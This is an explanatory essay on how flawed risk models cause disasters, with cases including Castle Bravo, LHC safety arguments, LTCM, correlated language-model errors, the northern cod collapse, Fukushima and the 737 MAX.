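Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo* that the fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with 23 people on board, one of whom later died.

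The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers expected lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, to be inert, but it supplied much of the explosion's energy. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, say this is false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). Their modern calculations show that lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield, and colleagues at another laboratory, Livermore, got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the original calculations may have misdescribed how materials behave under extreme conditions, but say that the real reason may never be known. The test is still an example of a badly wrong model, and experts also misidentified the mistake for decades.

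Besides the yield, the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) attributes the harm to poor analysis of the winds, the decision to go ahead in unfavorable weather, and the failure to evacuate nearby islands as a precaution.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw, and the risk if there is one

A record of similar predictions is a good place to start. The table shows the Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures for the 1954 test series, in megatons. After Bravo, the designers revised their predictions for the remaining tests.

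| Test | Original range | Revised range | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4–8 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5–7 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33–2.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1–6 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1–2.5 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Four of the five original ranges were wrong, as was one of the five revised ranges. The chance of a serious flaw in a new bomb design was therefore much higher than one in a thousand. The revised ranges did better partly because they were so wide that they ruled out little.

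Few risk reports have such a direct record, so Ord and colleagues look at mistakes in science generally. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. However, physics may be more reliable than medicine.

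An analyst can also estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If these are 99.9, 99 and 99.5 percent, the chance of a flaw is 1.6 percent. Longer arguments have more places where a mistake can occur. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of producing dangerous "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

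That safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. The analyst has to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem to someone who had never heard the argument. In the RHIC case, a flaw in the reasoning turned out to be harmless. In the 1954 tests, one of the four wrong predictions led to a disaster. That doesn't make the risk one in four for the later tests, because after Bravo the organizers enlarged the exclusion zone to a circle 850 miles across, so another surprise was less likely to hurt anyone.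 An agent can therefore reduce the harm from a wrong model without improving the model.

The final estimate may still be very uncertain. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk given a flaw is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, then when the reported risk is 1 in a billion, the overall risk could be anywhere from 2 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. The formula is mainly useful for showing which number needs more work.

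### Is this too much caution?

One objection is that a flaw could equally mean the report overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works only for actions with no plausible way of causing a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to worrying about AI and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

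Their own argument could also be wrong. But if it has even a 10 percent chance of being right, a reader who would otherwise accept an estimate of one in a billion should raise it to about one in 10 million.

For the LHC, they calculated how small the risk would have to be to keep expected deaths within a limit of 1,000. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They didn't claim that this chance was higher, only that nobody had shown it to be lower. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because even a risk many times the limit would most likely not have led to one.

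Additional arguments can lower the total if they are independent. Physicists assessing the LHC's safety argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if black holes could be both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about gravity, the chance that all three fail is at least that high. Similarly, when several banks use the same financial model, their agreement gives them no extra protection against its errors.

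## When many decision-makers rely on the same wrong model

Banks that share a financial model tend to act on its errors at the same time. Each bank may lose little through its own mistake, but the mistakes together can do serious damage.

### Small private losses, large public effects

A firm that sets a slightly wrong price loses an amount proportional to the square of its error, as at any flat optimum. The economists Akerlof and Yellen showed in 1985 that the effect on the whole economy can be proportional to the error itself. Let V(a, A) be an agent's payoff from its own action a when the average action is A. If all agents start at their best a and then err by the same small amount δ, each agent's payoff changes by about

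δ × ∂V/∂A.

An agent's own error adds only a term in δ², but no agent chooses A, so V is usually not flat in A.

For example, suppose the money supply falls by 5 percent. If every firm cut its prices by 5 percent, people could buy as much as before. But if half the firms leave their prices alone, each of them loses perhaps 0.25 percent of its revenue. The average price then falls by only 2.5 percent, so total sales fall by 2.5 percent. If the money supply falls by 1 percent, each firm that leaves its prices alone loses only 0.01 percent of its revenue, but total sales still fall by 0.5 percent.

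The gap widens if firms also want to stay close to their rivals' prices. If they give the average price and the money supply equal weight, the firms that adjust cut prices by only 3.3 percent, and total sales also fall by 3.3 percent. The inert firms' prices are closer to the ideal, so their loss shrinks to 0.11 percent while the recession gets worse.

*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* describes a similar effect in a competitive economy where some firms hire and produce more whenever demand rises. But a first-order fall in output causes a first-order loss to society only if output was already too low, for example because of unemployment.

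### Failing together

Suppose each of ten lenders uses a model that has a 1 percent chance of failing this year.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of lenders that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

When ten lenders share a model, failures happen less often, but all ten lenders fail together. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same as with separate models. But nine healthy lenders can take on the customers of one that fails, while nobody can replace all ten at once, so harm grows faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is about nine times greater with a shared model.

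Most models are neither identical nor independent. If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to language models that check each other's work. For two of the lenders, a correlation of only 0.25 raises the chance that both fail from 0.01 percent to 0.26 percent.

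### Sales that cause more sales

A shared model can also bring about the event it fails to predict. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous risk*, argue that shocks do the most damage when they arise or grow within a financial system rather than come from outside it.

Many banks and funds limit their value at risk, an estimate of the loss they should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. When prices fall, a fund has less capital and its measured risk rises, so it has to sell, which pushes prices down further.

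Suppose ten funds each have \$1 billion of capital and \$10 billion of the same bonds, the most their limits allow. A 1 percent fall in price costs each fund a tenth of its capital, so it must sell \$0.9 billion of bonds to get back within its limit. Every \$1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.05 percent. If each 1 percent fall causes sales that lower the price by another g percent, the total fall is

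1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) percent.

| Who follows the rule | Sales after a 1% fall | g | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fund | \$0.9 billion | 0.045 | 1.05% |
| Ten funds | \$9 billion | 0.45 | 1.8% |
| Ten funds, and measured risk also rises by a tenth | \$17 billion | 0.86 | 7.1% |

If g reaches 1, the selling continues until outside buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell. A fund that tests the rule on its own portfolio will find it almost harmless, because the test omits the other nine funds. If the funds adopted the rule only recently, past prices won't reveal the danger either.

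In *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001) simulated markets with and without Value-at-Risk limits. The limits led to lower prices, deeper and longer slumps, and more volatility. In *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices*, they later found that such limits can produce fat-tailed outcomes even when the outside shocks are normally distributed. The effect's strength in real markets depends on how many traders hold the same assets, which outsiders seldom know.

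### Long-Term Capital Management

The American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet mainly that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, describes it as highly skilled and well versed in finance theory. Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, helped run it.

According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had about \$4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998. By the end of August it held more than \$125 billion of assets, so a 4 percent loss on them would have wiped out all the capital it had in January. When Russia defaulted on its debt that month, investors around the world rushed into the safest securities, which widened the price gaps LTCM had bet would narrow. LTCM lost about \$1.8 billion in August. In September, the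 Federal Reserve organized a rescue in which 14 banks and brokers put in about \$3.6 billion.

The losses, the borrowing and the rescue are well established, but people disagree about which cause mattered most. In *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets treated excessive borrowing as the main policy issue, because it can spread one firm's problems to others. Danielsson and Shin use the crisis as an example of endogenous risk. On this view, other traders held similar positions, and their selling drove prices further against LTCM.

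Michael Mussa, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, blamed extraordinary bad luck. The Independent quoted him describing the market movements as "ten standard deviations out in the distribution", an event that, according to the model, should happen once in a thousand years. But under a normal distribution, a daily movement of that size would happen less than once in a hundred billion billion years, so it is far more likely that the model was wrong than that bad luck was to blame.

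The explanations are compatible, since borrowing turns a fall in prices into forced sales. Nobody knows how much of the loss came from other traders' selling, or whether LTCM's failure would have caused a wider collapse without the rescue.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, some funds that picked stocks with statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. They bought some stocks and bet against others so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. According to CXO Advisory's *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, such funds lost 5 to 30 percent in a month. LeCompte's updated version of the article adds that returns had fallen since 1995 as more money went into these strategies, and that funds needed 4.5 times as much leverage by 2007.

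*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the week by simulating a simple strategy that buys stocks that have just done badly and bets against those that have just done well. The strategy lost 1.2, 2.8 and 2.9 percent on August 7, 8 and 9, then gained 5.9 percent on August 10. A fund that bought \$4 of stocks and bet \$4 against others for each dollar of capital would have had four times these daily returns. It would have lost about 7 percent if it held on for all four days, but 25 percent if it had to sell everything after the third.

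Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk sold a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sale lowered the value of other funds' holdings and pressured them to sell too. The rebound supports this explanation, since losses caused by bad news about the companies would not normally have reversed within a day.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to estimate when the selling happened. They found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of August 1 and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn capital starting on August 8. The funds' losses are well documented, but Khandani and Lo call this sequence a conjecture.

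### How a better algorithm can lower the average

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can make decisions worse even without a crisis and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces.

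In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent. With a standard model of ranking errors, a firm's average payoffs are as follows.

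| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have got with their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the runner-up in the same ranking, even if it is wrong. An independent evaluator gives that firm a chance to find a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

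The loss here is about half a percent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, average payoffs fall only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under some assumptions about ranking errors, and sharing can even help under others. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing freely in a more general version of the model always get at least half the best possible total. This requires that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If a ranking can be biased enough, the loss has no limit.

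*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets in which language models act for the shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to the models' choices. The models agreed strongly at first, but how long they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Firms that use different language models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed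 more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

Shared errors limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

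Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula treats k voters with an average correlation of r as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

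Correlations between pairs of models can hide the risk that all the models fail together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as it would if failures were independent. All three could still fail together anywhere from zero to 25 percent of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. That is more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

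In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they adjusted for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question on which all the models make the same mistake looks like a hard question. When they added more varied models to the comparison, the estimated correlations rose again.

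When every model in a vote gets a question wrong, the harm to someone relying on the vote is the same whatever the reason, but the reason matters when deciding whether a different kind of model would help. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that judged whether statements were true, using the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the models' activity it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. How often both models are wrong also depends on each model's own error rate, so a more accurate checker can be better than one chosen only because it comes from a different family.

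### When is diversity worth its cost?

A shared model can be better than any of the separate models it replaces. If ten lenders pool equal amounts of similar data, they cut the random error in their estimates to about a third. More users can also find more faults, and one repair fixes the model for everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) adds that discrimination may be easier to detect when hiring depends on one ranking instead of on how many rankings interact.

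They also simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms hired better with separate estimates than with a single shared estimate of the same quality, but they did best when every firm used the average of the separate estimates. Averaging combines information from different evaluators, though collecting it may be too expensive in practice.

Critics worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have gotten none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm.

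They find the case for diversity stronger when agents have to discover what works. The driver who avoids a reopened bridge could learn that it is open from someone with a different map, but not if every map has the same error. Hedden and Raghavan proved a similar result for agents who choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. Over a long enough period, agents who share all their results are more likely to misidentify the better option than agents in several separate groups, because one unlucky run with that option can lead everyone to abandon it. A few agents who experiment can be enough to prevent this.

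Whether a shared model is better for the ten lenders depends on how quickly the harm grows as more of them fail together. If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, the shared model is better when its failure rate is below the separate models' rate of 1 percent. If the harm grows with the square of that number, the shared model's failure rate must be below about 0.11 percent, roughly a ninth of the separate models' rate. If the failure of all ten would be a catastrophe, even that rate may be too high.

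But this calculation assumes that the separate models fail independently. If 0.1 percentage points of each model's 1 percent risk comes from a flaw common to all ten, the shared model does as well with a failure rate of about 0.2 percent.

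## Three disasters compared with similar errors that were survived

Investigators of a disaster usually find that somebody relied on a wrong model, but they would often find the same if they investigated a success. Comparing a disaster with a similar error that people survived can show what else made a difference. Fisheries, nuclear power and aviation each provide such a pair. Useful questions for each case are what the model got wrong, what evidence existed before the loss, who could act on it, how much margin for error there was, and whether anyone could reverse the action.

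Three pairs of cases can show how these conditions work, but not how often each one matters. The cases are famous because of how they ended, and those in each pair differ in several ways at once. For example, a fish stock that recovered may have had managers who acted sooner, warmer water or both.

### Northern cod and Barents Sea cod

Foreign trawlers had depleted the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador by the mid-1970s, and in 1977 Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds. From 1984, the government aimed to let fleets take about 16 percent of the fishable stock each year (Emery 1992, *The Northern Cod Crisis*).

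In 1987, government scientists estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by three of them, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, reports that later work cut this estimate to about 0.9 million tonnes. A catch of 250,000 tonnes, which had looked like 17 percent of the stock, was really about 28 percent. The error was about as large as the one in the fishery model, where a survey overstated the stock by 60 percent.

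The scientists had two measures of the stock. One was the commercial catch rate, the amount of cod trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The other came from research ships and always indicated a smaller stock. The scientists usually chose an estimate midway between the two, because they had no good reason to trust one more than the other.

Catch rates rose partly because the trawlers became more efficient. Cod also gather in dense groups, which trawlers seek out. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, examined the catches of research ships from 1981 to 1992. The share of tows that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent, but the share that caught between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. Hutchings suggests that fish from less dense areas kept replenishing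 a few dense groups. A fleet that fished only those groups could therefore maintain its catch rate while taking a growing share of the remaining fish.

Both the commercial catch rates and the research survey misled the scientists. The survey gave an exceptionally high figure in 1986, after two low ones, and later data showed that it was far too high. The water had been unusually cold in both of the earlier years, so the scientists had a plausible reason to think those surveys had missed some fish and the new one was right. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* warns that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data.

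Inshore fishermen had noticed the trouble earlier. They used traps, nets and lines near the coast, and most relied on the cod's summer migration to bring the fish to them. They caught 36 percent less in 1986 than in 1982, and they openly doubted the official estimates. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), an inquiry for the fisheries minister, found that fishing had killed cod at least twice as fast as planned since 1977. It concluded that scientists might have recognized the fishermen's doubts as a warning if they had been less committed to the idea that the policy was working.

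By the autumn of 1988, the scientists knew they had overestimated the cod stock. Early in 1989 they calculated that the government's policy implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000, to limit job losses and keep the stock near its current size. Harris's interim report also recommended only about half of the reduction in fishing the policy required, on the grounds that the full cut would be too drastic for the people who depended on the fishery. In 1990 the final report called for an immediate reduction, but the minister would not lower that year's quota again. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* also documents nonscientific influences on the information the government released about cod.

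The Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, has another large cod stock, which Norway and the Soviet Union managed together. *Resiliency of Gadid Stocks to Fishing and Climate Change* (Kruse, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2008) includes a history of this fishery that describes a very similar error. Between 1977 and 1982, cold water crowded the cod into the southwest of the sea, so catch rates held up while the stock shrank rapidly. *The Northeast Arctic cod stock's place in the Barents Sea ecosystem* (Mehl) describes how, by the end of 1986, the stock of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, was seriously depleted. The cod grew slowly and ate more of their own young, so in 1987 and 1988 the cod stock was in a much worse state than scientists had predicted.

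Here managers quickly adjusted the quotas to match the evidence. The table compares Emery's figures for northern cod with those in JRN-AFWG's *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES subareas 1 and 2)*, an assessment by Russian and Norwegian scientists. All figures are in thousands of tonnes. The northern cod catches from 1989 on are provisional, and the Barents Sea catches include estimates of unreported fish.

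| Year | Northern cod quota | Northern cod catch | Barents Sea advice | Barents Sea quota | Barents Sea catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 530, revised to 320–360 | 590, revised to 451 | 435 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 335 | 300 | 332 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 172 | 160 | 212 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 215 | 215 | 319 |
| 1992 | 120, then closed | – | 250 | 356 | 513 |

The 1990 quota for Barents Sea cod was 73 percent lower than the original 1988 quota, and the 1990 quota for northern cod was 25 percent lower. By current estimates, the Barents Sea fleets caught cod aged 5 to 10 less than half as fast in 1990 as in 1987. The spawning stock (the total weight of adult fish) grew from 115,000 tonnes in 1987 to 803,000 in 1992.

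The spawning stock of cod off Newfoundland fell from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000 in four years, according to Emery. In February 1992 the government cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, a smaller reduction than a scientific panel had called for. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, hoped this would be enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis* quoted him as saying, "We have been in this area before, and the fishery has recovered."

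Crosbie had some basis for this belief. The stock had roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, after Canada removed most of the foreign trawlers. But by 1992 it was below its lowest level of the 1970s. On July 2, Crosbie announced a two-year closure of the fishery (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan*, 1992). The closure lasted until 2024, although small inshore fisheries operated in most years.

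A government that cuts a quota can raise it later, and it can pay people who lose work in the meantime, as Canada did after the closure. It has much less power to restore a fish stock. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (Sguotti, 2019) examined 19 collapsed cod stocks and found that two had fully recovered, six were recovering and 11 were still depleted.

The two seas differed in their numbers of young cod as well as in the speed of the cuts. At its lowest point in 1987, the Barents Sea's spawning stock was about as small as Emery's estimate for northern cod in 1992. But the Barents Sea contained an exceptionally large generation of young cod that had hatched in 1983, and the spawning stock began to grow before the deepest quota cuts. Off Newfoundland, the fish that hatched in 1986 and 1987 looked fairly numerous at first but then seemed to disappear.

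Water temperatures also differed. The Barents Sea warmed in 1989 and 1990, while the water off Newfoundland was particularly cold in 1991. Kjesbu and Bogstad (2014), in *Synergies between climate and management for Atlantic cod fisheries at high latitudes*, conclude that a favorable climate reinforced the effect of good management in the Barents Sea, partly by enlarging the area where cod could feed.

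Researchers still disagree about why the northern cod stock collapsed. Hutchings blamed excessive fishing alone. Survey estimates of the stock fell faster than the reported catches could explain, so either crews caught many fish without reporting them or many fish died of natural causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimates that natural deaths peaked between 1992 and 1994, at a rate that would leave 8 percent of the fish alive after a year even without fishing. American plaice, a flatfish that fleets were catching in small numbers, declined at about the same time, which also suggests that the environment played a part.

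Kruse and colleagues discuss one set of simulations in which the northern cod would have declined severely even under the quotas that the policy implied, but the higher quotas actually set caused a collapse. This seems the most plausible account. Faster quota cuts would have left far more fish, though they might not have prevented a crisis.

The recovery in the Barents Sea didn't last either. By 1997, fleets were fishing as intensively as in 1987. After a second recovery, the spawning stock fell again, and in 2025 it was at its lowest level since 2000. A rule that limited most changes in the quota to 20 percent a year contributed to this decline, because it kept fishing intensity well above the target for several years while the stock was shrinking. The rule gave the industry more stable quotas but delayed the kind of cut that had helped in 1990.

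### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami toward two nuclear power plants. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi, and Tohoku Electric ran Onagawa, about 120 kilometers farther north and closer to the epicenter. The operating reactors at both plants shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plants still needed electricity to cool it.

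The original designs of both plants rested on almost the same estimate of the largest likely tsunami, and both estimates were far too low.

| Height above the local reference level | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami in the original design | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
| Operator's accepted estimate by 2011 | 6.1 m | 13.6 m |
| Ground around the main buildings | 10 m for units 1–4 | 14.8 m, or 13.8 m after the earthquake |
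| Tsunami in March 2011 | About 14–15 m | About 13 m |

TEPCO cut a coastal bluff from more than 30 meters down to 10 before building its first four reactors there. This put the buildings on firmer rock and made it easier to pump seawater for cooling. Tohoku Electric also started with a tsunami estimate of about 3 meters, but a committee that included outside experts considered earthquakes as far back as 869 and chose a site level of 14.8 meters. The company later raised its estimate to 9.1 meters and then to 13.6. The site was already high enough for both, so the company did not need to discover its error in time.

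TEPCO had evidence that Fukushima Daiichi needed protection from a larger tsunami. In 2002, a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the northeastern coast, including places with no record of one. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters at the plant. Its managers doubted the assumption behind this figure, so they asked a committee of Japan's civil engineering society to study it and left the plant's defenses as they were. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

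A study can be worth waiting for, but the town that waited to drain its marsh ran no risk in the meantime, while TEPCO kept its reactors running. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They therefore knew what would happen if the estimate was right, even though they disagreed with it or didn't know how likely it was.

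It is harder to say what TEPCO should have done in 2008. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami. A new seawall would also have taken years to build. But the company could have taken smaller steps more quickly, such as fitting watertight doors and moving batteries and electrical equipment to higher ground.

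After a local government published a higher tsunami estimate, the operator of another plant, Tokai No. 2, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 meters. It finished the wall about six months before the earthquake. The tsunami there reached 5.4 meters. One pump failed because water got in through an opening that workers had not yet sealed, but the others kept cooling the emergency generators.

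At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the outside power lines, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the site, leaving only one of the 13 generators able to supply power. The cores of three reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody could reverse the damage once the fuel had melted.

The surviving generator belonged to unit 6. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on ground 3 meters higher than the first four reactors. Workers used it to supply both unit 5 and unit 6. The same wrong estimate applied across the site, but the slightly higher ground and the air-cooled generator helped keep these two reactors from melting.

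Onagawa's margin was small. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter, which left the site roughly 0.8 meters above the water. Seawater still entered one building through an underground passage and disabled two of unit 2's three emergency generators. One of the plant's five outside power lines survived, whereas Fukushima Daiichi lost all of its outside power. If the water at Onagawa had risen as high as it did in parts of Fukushima Daiichi, it would have reached the main buildings.

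Location may explain part of the difference in planning. The coast near Onagawa had suffered deadly tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, so its engineers had obvious reasons to worry. The coast at Fukushima had few large tsunamis on record. TEPCO's engineers relied on a short series of observations, as did the town with 50 years of flood records.

### The 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Many airliners therefore have software that lowers the nose when the angle seems too large. In 2008, 2018 and 2019, such software pushed aircraft downward because of false data.

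The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which made it handle differently at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the measured angle was too large, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, without comparing their readings.

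On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The captain could raise it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after each correction. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

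The crew could have stopped MCAS by turning off the stabilizer's electric motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the false reading also set off warnings about speed, altitude and a possible stall. Another alert should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft, including this one.

Boeing had two wrong models, one of the aircraft's angle and one of how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

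The day before the crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, the crew turned off the motor and flew on safely to Jakarta. Their report to maintenance left out the stall warning and the fact that they had turned off the motor, so the next crew lacked the most useful evidence about the fault.

After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and reminded pilots how to turn off the stabilizer motor. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after takeoff. The crew turned off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently switched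 the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

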